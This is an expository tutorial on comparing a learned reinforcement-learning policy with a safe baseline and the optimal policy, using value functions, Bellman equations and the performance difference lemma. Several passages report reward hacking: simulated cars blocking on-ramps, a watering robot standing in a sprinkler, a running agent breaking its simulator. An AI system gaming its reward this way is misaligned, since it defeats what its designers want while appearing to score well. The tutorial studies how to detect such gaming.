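# Comparing a Learned Policy with a Safe Baseline and the Optimal Policy in Reinforcement Learning

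## Policies, rewards and value functions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that scores the result (the reward), and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A project often has three policies to compare: the baseline policy, which already works acceptably and is the starting point for learning; the learned policy, which training produced; and the optimal policy, which no other policy can beat and which may exist only in theory. Value functions provide a common scale for comparing the learned policy with the other two.

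### The Markov decision process

Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states (the situations the program can be in), a set of actions, the transition probabilities $p(s' \mid s,a)$ of reaching state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$. The discount factor satisfies $0 \le \gamma < 1$ and makes later rewards count for less. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of each action in each state. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

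The Markov assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. As Ghasemi and Ebrahimi (2024) explain in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, the state must therefore include everything from the past that still affects the future. If a robot's brakes wear down and the state omits the wear, the model is wrong, and so are the values computed from it. Including the whole history in the state always fixes this, but it makes the problem much larger.

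For example, a delivery robot might have four speed settings. It leaves the depot with a load, drives its round at one setting and returns. Every round begins from the same situation, so this MDP has a single state, and the only choice is the speed setting. At higher settings, the robot drops off more parcels but also breaks more of them. The figures are invented, and the parcel counts are averages per round.

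| Speed setting | Probability under the baseline policy | Parcels dropped off | Parcels that arrive intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 8 | 1 |

The owner wants parcels to arrive intact, so the last column is the reward.

The return of a run, $G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, is the discounted sum of its rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a parcel delivered intact in the next round counts 0.9 times as much as one delivered now, and a parcel delivered intact ten rounds from now counts about 0.35 times as much. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, also interprets $1-\gamma$ as the probability that the run ends at the next step, so $\gamma = 0.9$ suits a robot expected to run for about ten more rounds.

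### Value, action value and advantage

Returns vary from run to run, because chance enters through the policy and the transitions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return of a run that starts there:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,G \mid s_0 = s\,].$$

The action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when the run begins with action $a$, whatever the policy would have chosen, and follows $\pi$ from the next step on. The difference between the two is the advantage,

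$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

which measures how much one departure from the policy gains or loses if the program then goes back to it.

The robot's baseline policy averages $0.5 \times 2 + 0.3 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 5 + 0.05 \times 1 = 3$ intact parcels per round. The discount weights $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots$ sum to 10, so the baseline's value is 30. Driving one round at a chosen setting and then returning to the baseline yields that round's reward plus $0.9 \times 30 = 27$. The four action values are therefore 29, 31, 32 and 28. Subtracting the baseline's value of 30 gives advantages of −1, +1, +2 and −2. These average zero when weighted by the baseline's action probabilities, as any policy's advantages do when weighted by its own probabilities.

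Those four numbers already show how to beat the baseline: move probability away from settings 1 and 4 and towards 2 and 3. The policy improvement theorem makes this general. If a new policy picks actions whose advantages under the baseline average zero or more in every state, then its value is at least the baseline's in every state. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, point out that the converse can fail, so a policy may improve on the baseline without passing this test. (The exact size of an improvement also follows from advantages, through a result called the performance difference lemma.)

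### The Bellman equations

A value is an expectation over infinitely many steps, yet a one-step relation pins it down. For a fixed policy the Bellman equation is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The value of a state is the reward of the next step plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions that the policy would take. This gives one linear equation per state, and solving the equations gives the policy's value in every state, even if the policy is a bad one. For the robot's baseline there is only one equation, $V = 3 + 0.9V$, and its solution is again 30.

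The Bellman optimality equation puts a maximum where the average over actions stood:

$$V^{*}(s) = \max_a \left[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{*}(s')\right].$$

The Bellman optimality equation gives the value of each state under the best possible behaviour, without reference to a particular policy. An optimal policy then takes, in each state, an action that attains the maximum in the equation. This equation and the Bellman equation for a given policy each have exactly one solution, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) treats as crucial. Without uniqueness, "the value of the baseline" and "the optimal value" would not be definite numbers. In reinforcement learning, evaluating a given policy is called "prediction" and finding the best one is called "control", terms that Rawat (2026) explains for economists in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. Comparing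 the three policies requires prediction for the baseline and the learned policy, and control for the optimal policy.

The robot example has only one state, so its equations don't show how actions lead from one state to another. Murphy illustrates this with a corridor of five cells. A run ends when it reaches either end cell. Entering the lower end gives a reward of 1, every other step gives 0, and the two actions are "up" and "down". Going down is best from every inner cell. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the optimal values of the three inner cells are 1 next to the goal, 0.9 one cell further up and 0.81 at the top, since each extra step multiplies the value by 0.9. Two other policies do worse. One chooses up or down with equal probability at every step. The other goes down from the bottom and middle inner cells but up from the top one, into the end cell that gives no reward.

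| Inner cell | Coin toss | Up from the top, down elsewhere | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.17 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Middle | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Bottom | 0.67 | 1 | 1 |

The coin-toss column comes from three linear equations; the one for the middle cell, for instance, is $V_{\text{mid}} = 0.45\,V_{\text{top}} + 0.45\,V_{\text{bottom}}$.

Neither of the worse policies beats the other in every cell. Comparing values state by state gives only a partial ordering of policies, as Ghasemi and Ebrahimi note, and many pairs can't be ranked. However, according to Murphy, every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one optimal deterministic policy, which is best from every state, and if there are several, they share the same values.

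To rank any two policies one needs a single number for each, and the usual choice is the value averaged over starting states,

$$J(\pi) = \sum_s p_0(s)\, V^{\pi}(s),$$

where $p_0(s)$ is the probability that a run starts in state $s$. The ranking can depend on $p_0$. If runs start in each inner cell equally often, the coin toss scores 0.41 and the other policy 0.63. If all runs start at the top, the scores are 0.17 and 0, and the coin toss wins. Nadjahi and colleagues avoid the dependence by calling a policy an improvement only if its value is at least the baseline's in every state. That is a stricter demand, since a policy that meets it does no worse on average from any mix of starting states, whereas a better average can conceal a state in which things got worse.

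### The occupancy measure

Value also has a form that looks at where a policy spends its time. Write out the expected return, sum over states and actions first and over time afterwards, and it becomes

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a) \underbrace{\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)}_{\text{discounted visits to } (s,a)}.$$

Over all states and actions the discounted visits add up to $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying them by $1-\gamma$ turns them into shares that add up to 1, and these shares are the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi(s,a)$. Value is then expected reward under the occupancy measure, apart from a constant:

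$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, R(s,a).$$

In the corridor, a run that starts at the top and always goes down makes discounted visits of 1, 0.9 and 0.81 to the three inner cells. Only the last step earns a reward, which is 1, so the value is 0.81, which agrees with the Bellman equation. The corresponding shares are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and the remaining 0.729 belongs to the end cell, where nothing more happens. The shares also fit Murphy's interpretation of the discount factor, in which every step has a chance $1-\gamma$ of being the last. Then $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the run stops at state $s$ and action $a$.

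Papers differ on whether the occupancy measure includes the factor $1-\gamma$. *Cautious Actor-Critic* (2021) leaves it out and counts states only. *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes it, and *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) defines both versions with separate symbols. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) also includes the factor in the return, so the robot's baseline has a return of 3 instead of the ordinary value of 30. The choice doesn't change which of two policies is better or any ratio of differences, but it matters when comparing figures across papers, because the two scales differ by a factor of 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

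The occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ describes what a policy does, and its definition does not involve the reward, so we can use it to evaluate the policy under any reward function. The robot has a single state, so its baseline's occupancy measure is the column of probabilities in the table. The baseline's expected reward per round is 3 if the reward counts intact parcels and 3.5 if it counts parcels dropped off.

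### True reward and proxy reward

Every later comparison depends on the distinction between the true reward, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy reward, which training optimises and which only approximates the true one. Designers usually use a proxy because the true reward is hard to specify. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to weigh arrival time, comfort, traffic law and more, many of which are hard to measure. Even the form $R(s,a)$ is a simplification because, as Murphy notes, one often cannot tell from a single state or step whether the program has reached a goal, such as shearing a sheep in a video game.

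If the robot's owner counts parcels at the doorstep and nobody opens the boxes, training on that count leads the robot to choose setting 4 in every round. We can compare this learned policy with the baseline in several ways.

- Set the learned policy's training score, 8 per round, against the baseline's 3 intact parcels. The two figures count different things, and the difference between them means nothing.
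- Score both policies by parcels dropped off. The comparison is now consistent, 8 against 3.5, and it favours the policy that smashes seven parcels in eight.
- Score both by parcels that arrive intact. The learned policy earns 1 and the baseline 3.

To choose which policy to run, the owner needs the comparison by intact parcels. All policies must therefore be scored by the same reward, and it must be the true one. This holds even for a policy trained on a different reward, because the broken parcels will arrive whatever the training signal was. The optimal policy must likewise be optimal for the true reward, not for the proxy, whose best policy is the worst of the four fixed settings in this example.

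Laidlaw and colleagues show the same pattern in a traffic simulator, where a few autonomous cars drive among many human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. The cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which raised average speed by keeping the highway clear but left drivers on the ramps waiting indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues scored all their policies by the true reward, including one trained on it directly. They call it reward hacking when a policy trained on a proxy scores below the baseline.

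Even harmless changes to the training reward can spoil a comparison. Engineers often add a bonus to guide learning, which is called reward shaping. Murphy warns that a football-playing program rewarded for touching the ball may learn to tap it over and over. A bonus of $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ at each step, where $\Phi$ is a bounded function of the state, avoids this problem because the discounted bonuses add up to $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. The order of policies stays the same, but the reported return shifts by $-\Phi(s_0)$. Comparing a shaped return from the training log with an unshaped return for the baseline will therefore show a false improvement or loss. Scoring all policies again with the same true reward, discount factor and distribution of starting states avoids this error.

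### Two meanings of "safe"

Many papers call the baseline the safe policy, and they call a learned policy safe if it does no worse. Nadjahi and colleagues use the word this way, aiming for a policy that, with high probability, performs at least as well as the one that collected the data. The probability refers to the data, because a small or unlucky sample may mislead the training. The guarantee does not cover single runs, because value is an expectation, and a policy with a higher value than the baseline can still perform terribly in some of them.

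In other work, "safe" means that a policy never breaks a stated constraint, such as a speed limit or a ban on entering a certain area. Meeting a constraint is different from performing at least as well as the baseline. Suppose the robot's constraint is that no parcel may arrive broken. A policy that always drives at setting 1 meets this constraint but delivers only 2 intact parcels per round, compared with the baseline's 3. A policy that always drives at setting 3 delivers 5 but breaks an average of one parcel per round. The baseline itself violates the constraint whenever it picks setting 3 or 4, which it does in one round in five.

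From here on, "safe" means no worse than the baseline in true value. Adding constraints does not make it easier to choose a true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues remark that constrained training can stop misbehaviour caused by a flawed reward, but that it moves the difficulty from writing the reward to writing the constraints and their weights. An absolute constraint must be checked separately, because a policy can have a high value and still violate the constraint any number of times if the reward does not penalise violations.

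## Computing the three values and the gaps between them

When the designer knows the transition probabilities and the true reward, calculation alone yields all three values, and nobody has to run the program. The procedure has four steps:

1. Solve the Bellman equation for the baseline policy $\pi_b$, which gives its value in every state.
2. Solve the same equation for the learned policy $\pi$.
3. Solve the Bellman optimality equation, which gives the optimal values and an optimal policy $\pi^*$.
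4. Average each set of values over the same starting states and compare the averages.

Three figures describe the result:

$$\text{improvement} = J(\pi) - J(\pi_b), \qquad \text{shortfall} = J(\pi^*) - J(\pi),$$

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_b)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_b)}.$$

Improvement and shortfall add up to the gap between the baseline and the optimum. Improvement as a share of this gap is 0% for a policy that only matches the baseline, 100% for an optimal policy and negative for a policy that does worse than the baseline. Nadjahi and colleagues used this ratio in experiments on randomly generated MDPs because each run had a different MDP and baseline, so raw values would not have been comparable across runs.

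### A robot that can break down

The parcel robot begins every round in the same state, so its speed has no lasting effects. In a second version of the example, with new rewards, speed does have lasting effects. The robot now has two states, working and broken. If it breaks during a step, it still earns that step's reward but earns nothing afterward. All runs start in the working state, the discount factor is 0.9, and each of the four policies keeps the robot at one speed.

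| Policy | Reward per step while working | Probability of breaking per step | Value | Improvement over careful | Shortfall | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3.79 | 0% |
| Brisk | 1.5 | 0.02 | 12.71 | 2.71 | 1.08 | 71% |
| Fast | 2 | 0.05 | 13.79 | 3.79 | 0 | 100% |
| Reckless | 3 | 0.3 | 8.11 | −1.89 | 5.68 | −50% |

The broken state has value zero, so the Bellman equation for a policy with reward $r$ and breaking probability $q$ is $V = r + 0.9(1-q)V$, which gives $V = r/(1 - 0.9(1-q))$. For brisk, this is $1.5/0.118 = 12.71$. If careful is the baseline and training produced brisk, the learned policy is 2.71 above the baseline and 1.08 below the optimal value, so it has closed 71% of the gap between them.

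Brisk's value is 27% higher than careful's, but that percentage depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to the reward of every step, in both states, raises all four values by 10. This lowers the percentage to 14% but leaves the improvement, shortfall and share unchanged.

Now suppose that training used a proxy that rewards the speed the controller commands, even after a breakdown. Under this proxy, the four policies have values of 10, 15, 20 and 30. Training therefore selects reckless, which closes 100% of the gap under the proxy but −50% under the true reward. The proxy ranks careful, brisk and fast correctly relative to each other, and misranks only reckless, the policy that breaks down most often.

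### Solving for the optimum

Evaluating a given policy means solving a system of linear equations. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives the solution as $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P^\pi)^{-1} r^\pi$, where $P^\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the policy and $r^\pi$ its expected rewards. One can use a standard solver, or start from a guess and repeatedly apply the right-hand side of the Bellman equation until the values hardly change. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) recommends solving for the state values first and deriving the action values from them, because this takes one equation per state instead of one per state-action pair (two instead of eight for the robot).

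The optimality equation is nonlinear because it contains a maximum, so it needs a different method. Policy iteration alternates between evaluating a policy and switching, in each state, to the action with the highest action value. When it starts from the careful policy, the action values in the working state are 10 for careful, 10.32 for brisk, 10.55 for fast and 9.3 for reckless. It therefore switches to fast, which it evaluates at 13.79. No other action now does better, so it stops. Murphy gives the general rule that policy iteration stops when the policy already picks the best action according to its own values.

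Value iteration skips the full policy evaluation. It starts from any set of values, often zeros, and repeatedly applies the right-hand side of the optimality equation. The value of the robot's working state goes from 0 to 3, then to 4.89 and 6.18. The reckless action attains the maximum in the first two sweeps, because a robot with only one or two steps left loses little by breaking. From the third sweep on, the fast action attains it. The estimate comes within 0.01 of the optimal value, 13.79, after 46 sweeps.

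Each sweep multiplies the error by at most $\gamma$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this to show that $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\log(\text{initial error}/\text{target error})$ sweeps suffice, which is 73 for the robot. This number does not grow with the number of states and actions, although each sweep takes longer in a larger problem. It grows with the horizon, because the factor in front of the logarithm is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

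These methods rely on accurate values. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) cites a bound for a policy that picks the actions with the highest estimated values when those estimates are wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. The new policy's value can be lower than the original policy's by as much as $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$ that is 18 times the error, so an error of 0.1 could lower the policy's value by up to 1.8.

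### The performance difference lemma

Subtracting two values gives the size of an improvement but not its source. The performance difference lemma breaks the improvement down into contributions from single actions:

$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma} \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, A^{\pi_b}(s,a).$$

The advantages are the baseline's, and the weights are the learned policy's occupancy measure, which is the discounted share of time the policy spends in each state-action pair.

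To derive the lemma, follow a run of the learned policy and record, at each step, the quantity

$$r_t + \gamma V^{\pi_b}(s_{t+1}) - V^{\pi_b}(s_t).$$

This is the reward received, plus the discounted baseline value of the next state, minus the baseline value of the present one. Its average, given the state and the action, is the advantage $A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$. Multiply each step's quantity by $\gamma^t$ and add up the steps from 0 to $m$. Each baseline value between the two ends of the run now occurs twice, once with a plus sign as the value of the next state and once with a minus sign as the value of the present state, and the two cancel. What remains is

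$$\sum_{t=0}^{m} \gamma^t r_t \;-\; V^{\pi_b}(s_0) \;+\; \gamma^{m+1} V^{\pi_b}(s_{m+1}).$$

As $m$ grows, the last term goes to zero because the values are bounded and $\gamma$ is below 1. The discounted sum of rewards, averaged over runs, is the learned policy's value. So the improvement from $s_0$ equals the expected discounted sum of advantages, and grouping that sum by state and action gives the lemma.

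*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the lemma in this way and cites Kakade and Langford for it. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) traces it back to Howard's 1960 work. Kakade and Langford multiply all values by $1-\gamma$, which would give the robot's policies values of 1, 1.27, 1.38 and 0.81. The advantages shrink by the same factor, so the formula has the same form under both conventions.

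With careful as the baseline, a robot that drives briskly for one step and then returns to careful has a value of $1.5 + 0.9 \times 0.98 \times 10 = 10.32$, so brisk has an advantage of 0.32 over careful. A brisk robot spends 84.7% of its discounted time in the working state, and all advantages are zero in the broken state. The improvement is therefore $10 \times 0.847 \times 0.32 = 2.71$, as before.

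| Learned policy | Advantage over careful | Share of discounted time working | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brisk | 0.32 | 84.7% | 2.71 |
| Fast | 0.55 | 69.0% | 3.79 |
| Reckless | −0.70 | 27.0% | −1.89 |

Weighting by the baseline's occupancy measure would overstate the improvements, giving 3.2 for brisk and 5.5 for fast, because a careful robot never breaks. Kakade and Langford show that the baseline's weights are nearly right when the policy changes only a little. For example, a robot that drives briskly in a random tenth of its steps and carefully in the rest has a value of 10.31. Its true improvement is 0.314, and the baseline's weights give 0.32.

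The baseline's occupancy measure does give the exact gap when paired with the learned policy's action values. Nadjahi and colleagues state both versions. For a robot that will drive briskly from the next step on, one brisk step is worth 12.71 and one careful step 12.44, a difference of 0.271. The careful robot is always in the working state, so the gap is again $10 \times 0.271 = 2.71$.

The shortfall follows from the same lemma, with the optimal policy replacing the learned one and the learned policy replacing the baseline. One fast step has an advantage of 0.157 over brisk, and a fast robot works for 69.0% of its discounted time, so the shortfall is $10 \times 0.690 \times 0.157 = 1.08$. Kakade and Langford point out that the weights in this calculation come from the states that the optimal policy visits, which the learned policy may rarely reach. The learned policy's advantages can then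 be close to zero in almost every state it visits even though its shortfall is large, which is one reason training can stall far from the optimum.

The derivation does not require $V^{\pi_b}$ to be the value of a policy. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves the lemma for an arbitrary function $V$, so the lemma can also be used to check a computed value. Suppose someone guesses that brisk is worth 12. Applying the Bellman equation once gives $1.5 + 0.882 \times 12 = 12.084$, which is 0.084 more than the guess. Multiplying 0.084 by $10 \times 0.847$ gives 0.71, the amount by which the guess is too low.

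The same reasoning bounds the error of an iterative solver. If the solver stops once the values change by less than 0.01 per sweep, the values before the last sweep may be off by up to 0.1 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and up to 1 at $\gamma = 0.99$. An error of 1 would be almost as large as brisk's shortfall, so the tolerance should be small compared with the gaps, not just the values.

### Improvement in every state and improvement on average

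The robot has only one starting state that matters, so there is only one improvement over the baseline to compute. With several starting states, the improvement can be positive in some and negative in others. Suppose that a learned policy gains 3 over the baseline in 90% of starts and loses 10 in the remaining 10%. The average improvement is $0.9 \times 3 - 0.1 \times 10 = +1.7$, so the policy is better on average, but it fails the stricter statewise test because it does worse than the baseline in some starting states.

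The average also holds only for the stated mix of starts. If the bad starts rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the average improvement becomes −0.9, with no change in either policy. The average improvement is zero when bad starts make up 3/13 of the total, or about 23%. Similarly, Kakade and Langford conclude that a training update that raises the average value under one distribution of starting states may not raise it under another.

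The right test depends on whether gains from some starting states can make up for losses from others. An owner who adds up parcels over a year may accept the trade. If each starting state is a different patient or customer, the people in the bad 10% get nothing from the gains of the rest. When the model is known, checking every state takes no extra computation, because the Bellman equations already give both policies' values for each state. Checking is harder when values come from test runs, because few runs start in rare states. Even Nadjahi and colleagues, who use a statewise definition, measure performance on the random MDPs from a single initial state.

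The shortfall does not have this problem. Some optimal policy is best from every state at once, so the shortfall is never negative anywhere.

With several start states, averaging the share of the gap closed from each state is not the same as computing the share from averaged values. If we replace the coin toss in the five-cell corridor with a policy that goes up from the top inner cell and down elsewhere, the new policy closes −27% of the gap from the top inner cell and 100% from each of the other two. These shares average 58%, but averaging the values first and then dividing gives 46%. The 46% figure matches $J$, while the 58% figure gives each cell the same weight regardless of the size of its gap.

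### When the share misleads

The share is calculated by dividing by the gap between the baseline and the optimum, so it becomes unstable as the gap gets small. If the robot's baseline is the brisk policy instead of the careful one, the gap shrinks from 3.79 to 1.08, and an error of 0.1 in the learned policy's value shifts the share by 9 percentage points instead of 3. A learned policy that fell back to the careful policy would then have a share of −251%. If the baseline is already optimal, the gap is zero and the share is undefined.

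The random MDPs of Nadjahi and colleagues show how strongly the scale depends on the baseline. Each baseline's value lies a chosen fraction of the way from the value of a uniformly random policy to that of the optimal policy. When that fraction is 0.1, a learned policy that is no better than random has a share of −11%. When it is 0.9, the same policy has a share of −900%, because the divisor, the gap between the baseline and the optimal policy, is only a tenth of the full distance. The strongest baselines therefore dominate an average of shares over such cases.

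A high share can also reflect a very small improvement. Closing 90% of a gap of 0.01 gains 0.009, and for that an owner might reasonably keep the old policy. Reporting the improvement and shortfall next to the share, in the units of the true reward, avoids both misreadings.

### Normalised benchmark scores

Published results often use the same formula with other reference policies. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, introduced a widely used set of test tasks for offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot gather more. They normalise scores as

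$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}}.$$

A uniformly random policy replaces the baseline, and an expert policy replaces the optimal policy. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, *Offline Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Q-Function Regularization* (2023) lists returns of −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert, so a return of 5,000 becomes a score of 42.5.

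The expert is not always close to optimal. For the simulated running and hopping tasks, Fu and colleagues used a policy trained with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. For some navigation and traffic tasks, they used the hand-designed controller that collected the data, and for others, an estimate of the highest possible score. A policy can therefore score above 100, and subtracting its score from 100 does not give its shortfall from the optimal policy.

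The scores also leave out discounting, which can change how policies rank. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes them as normalised undiscounted average returns. Over 100 undiscounted steps, the careful robot earns 100, the brisk one about 65, the fast one about 40 and the reckless one 10. The careful robot ranks first here, although its discounted value is the second-lowest of the four.

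Projects don't usually start from the random policy either, so finding out whether training improved on the data-collecting policy requires a different reference point. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) reports scores for behaviour cloning, which imitates the actions in the data and can stand in for the baseline. The paper compares it with three methods that improve on the imitated policy in a single step. The last column below treats the expert as if it were optimal.

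| Task and data | Behaviour cloning | Best one-step method | Gain | Share of the distance to 100 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 42.1 | 55.6 | 13.5 | 23% |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 21.2 | 94.1 | 72.9 | 93% |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 93.6 | 112.9 | 19.3 | 302% |

The share for Walker2d is based on a small gap and an expert that is not optimal. It is also very imprecise because the behaviour-cloning score has a standard error of 5.6. Raising that score by one standard error, to 99.2, would increase the share to about 1,700%, and lowering the score by one standard error would reduce the share to about 210%. The gain of 19.3 points is much easier to interpret.

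A policy can have a positive normalised score and still do worse than the policy it started from. In a task where a simulated hand hammers a nail, behaviour cloning scores 0.5. Starting from the cloned policy, one of the three one-step methods scores 0.2, which is better than the random policy but worse than behaviour cloning.

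## Choosing the baseline, the true reward and the optimal reference

The breakdown example specified the baseline, the true reward and the optimal policy. In a real project, someone has to choose them, and each choice can change the conclusion about the same learned policy.

### The baseline

The natural baseline is whatever would run if the owner rejected the learned policy. Laidlaw and colleagues reason that if a policy trained on a proxy earns less true reward than the baseline, the designer may be better off keeping the baseline. A plant with a working controller should therefore use that controller as its baseline, and a hospital where doctors set the doses should use the doctors' decisions. A company that trains a chatbot usually uses the supervised model, a language model trained to imitate example answers without reinforcement learning. If the company already offers an earlier chatbot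 trained with reinforcement learning, the supervised model is too easy to beat.

Some of these baselines are easier to specify than others. A controller is a program that anyone can run again in any situation. A language model gives an exact probability for each possible answer. When the baseline is human behavior, researchers have only records of it, so they use a model in place of the people. The table lists the five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues study. A reward model is a network that predicts which of several answers people would prefer.

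| Task | Baseline | Proxy reward | Stand-in for the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Imitation of a standard model of human driving | Average speed | Negative average commute time |
| Insulin dosing | Imitation of a tuned feedback controller | Gives priority to the cost of insulin | Standard measure of health risk |
| Pandemic response | Imitation of hand-written and real government strategies | Omits the political cost of some decisions | Includes the political cost |
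| Chatbot answers | Supervised language model | Small reward model | Large reward model |
| Tomato watering | Policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions | Also pays for standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | Depends on the tomatoes actually watered |

In the traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks, the baseline is a behaviour-cloning policy, so a learned policy can outperform the baseline and still do worse than the controller or driver model that the baseline imitates. The pandemic baseline also blends several strategies and may not match what any one government did.

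For the tomato task, Laidlaw and colleagues added the random actions to leave room for improvement. If the delivery robot's optimal policy picks one of the four speeds at random in a tenth of its steps, its value drops from 13.79 to 13.35. A learned policy can then gain 0.44 just by dropping the random actions.

A weak baseline makes any learned policy look better. Suppose training produced the brisk policy, worth 12.71. Compared with careful, it improves by 2.71 and closes 71% of the gap to the optimal policy. Compared with reckless, it improves by 4.60 and closes 81%. If the owner was already running the fast policy, switching to brisk loses 1.08. The shortfall from the optimal policy is 1.08 in all three cases because it does not depend on the baseline.

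### A baseline estimated from logs

Records from a clinic or a dialogue system often show what people saw and did, but not the rule they followed. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, study what happens when the baseline has to come from such records. Their estimate $\hat\pi_b$ gives each action the share of times that people chose it in that state, and equal probabilities in states that never occur in the log. They then split the improvement over the true baseline into two parts:

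$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_b) = \big[J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi_b)\big] + \big[J(\hat\pi_b) - J(\pi_b)\big].$$

The first bracket is the improvement over the estimate, which a training method can guarantee as if the estimate were the real baseline. The second bracket is the error of the estimate. Simão and colleagues show that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, this error lowers the guarantee by no more than

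$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{3|S||A| + 4\log(1/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest absolute reward, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $N$ is the number of logged runs. For the two-state robot with 1,000 runs and $\delta = 0.05$, this is 8.0, which exceeds the 5.68 between the best and the worst of its four policies. It takes about 8,800 runs to bring the term down to 2.71, brisk's improvement over careful.

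No setting of the training method reduces this term. Simão and colleagues explain that otherwise one could take an empty log, pretend that an optimal policy had produced it, and claim a guaranteed improvement on the optimum. The formula uses the number of runs rather than the number of steps, because later states in a run depend on earlier ones. A few very long runs may therefore still give a poor estimate.

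In the experiments, the loss was much smaller than the formula's upper bound. On random MDPs, the estimated baseline scored slightly below the true one with small datasets and soon caught up as the data grew. The loss was larger in a simulated helicopter task with continuous states, where the baseline was estimated either with a neural network or by counting similar situations in the data. The table gives average performance over 1,000 datasets of each size. SPIBB is a training method that keeps the baseline's action probabilities wherever the data contain too few examples, and Soft-SPIBB allows limited deviations there.

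| Policy | 3,000 transitions | 10,000 transitions |
|---|---|---|
| True baseline | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| Neural estimate of the baseline | 1.47 | 1.88 |
| Count-based estimate of the baseline | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.85 | 3.34 |
| SPIBB with the count-based estimate | 2.23 | 2.75 |
| Soft-SPIBB with the true baseline | 2.99 | 3.54 |
| Soft-SPIBB with the count-based estimate | 2.66 | 3.45 |

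With 3,000 transitions, SPIBB with the count-based estimate improves on that estimate by 1.01 but falls 0.04 short of the policy that produced the data. Someone who compared it only with the estimate would report a large improvement where there was none. Comparing a learned policy with the behaviour-cloning scores that Brandfonbrener and colleagues report can overstate its improvement in the same way.

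If the log includes the true reward, the average logged return directly estimates the real baseline's value, because the real baseline generated the log. The project then needs the imitation only to constrain training, not to set the standard to beat.

### Stand-ins for the true reward

The true reward of a real task is rarely available in full, so experiments use a stand-in and withhold it from training. In the tomato task, the stand-in is a hidden performance score that depends on the tomatoes actually watered, regardless of what the robot perceives. A policy cannot learn to exploit a score that is never used in training, but researchers may still use the score to choose between policies. Laidlaw and colleagues tried up to 14 strengths of one penalty for departing from the baseline, with five runs each, and reported the strength that scored best. Part of its advantage may be luck, and if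 the score had a flaw, this selection would favour policies that exploit it.

Training directly on a performance score can fail more visibly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a program for the HalfCheetah running task that learned to cartwheel and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

The traffic, insulin and pandemic tasks use a fuller reward that includes things the proxy leaves out or underweights. People wrote these rewards too, and a policy can exploit whatever they omitted. For example, average commute time can improve while a few drivers wait far longer. A policy trained only on health risk gets no reward for using less insulin, which matters if the hospital has to pay for it.

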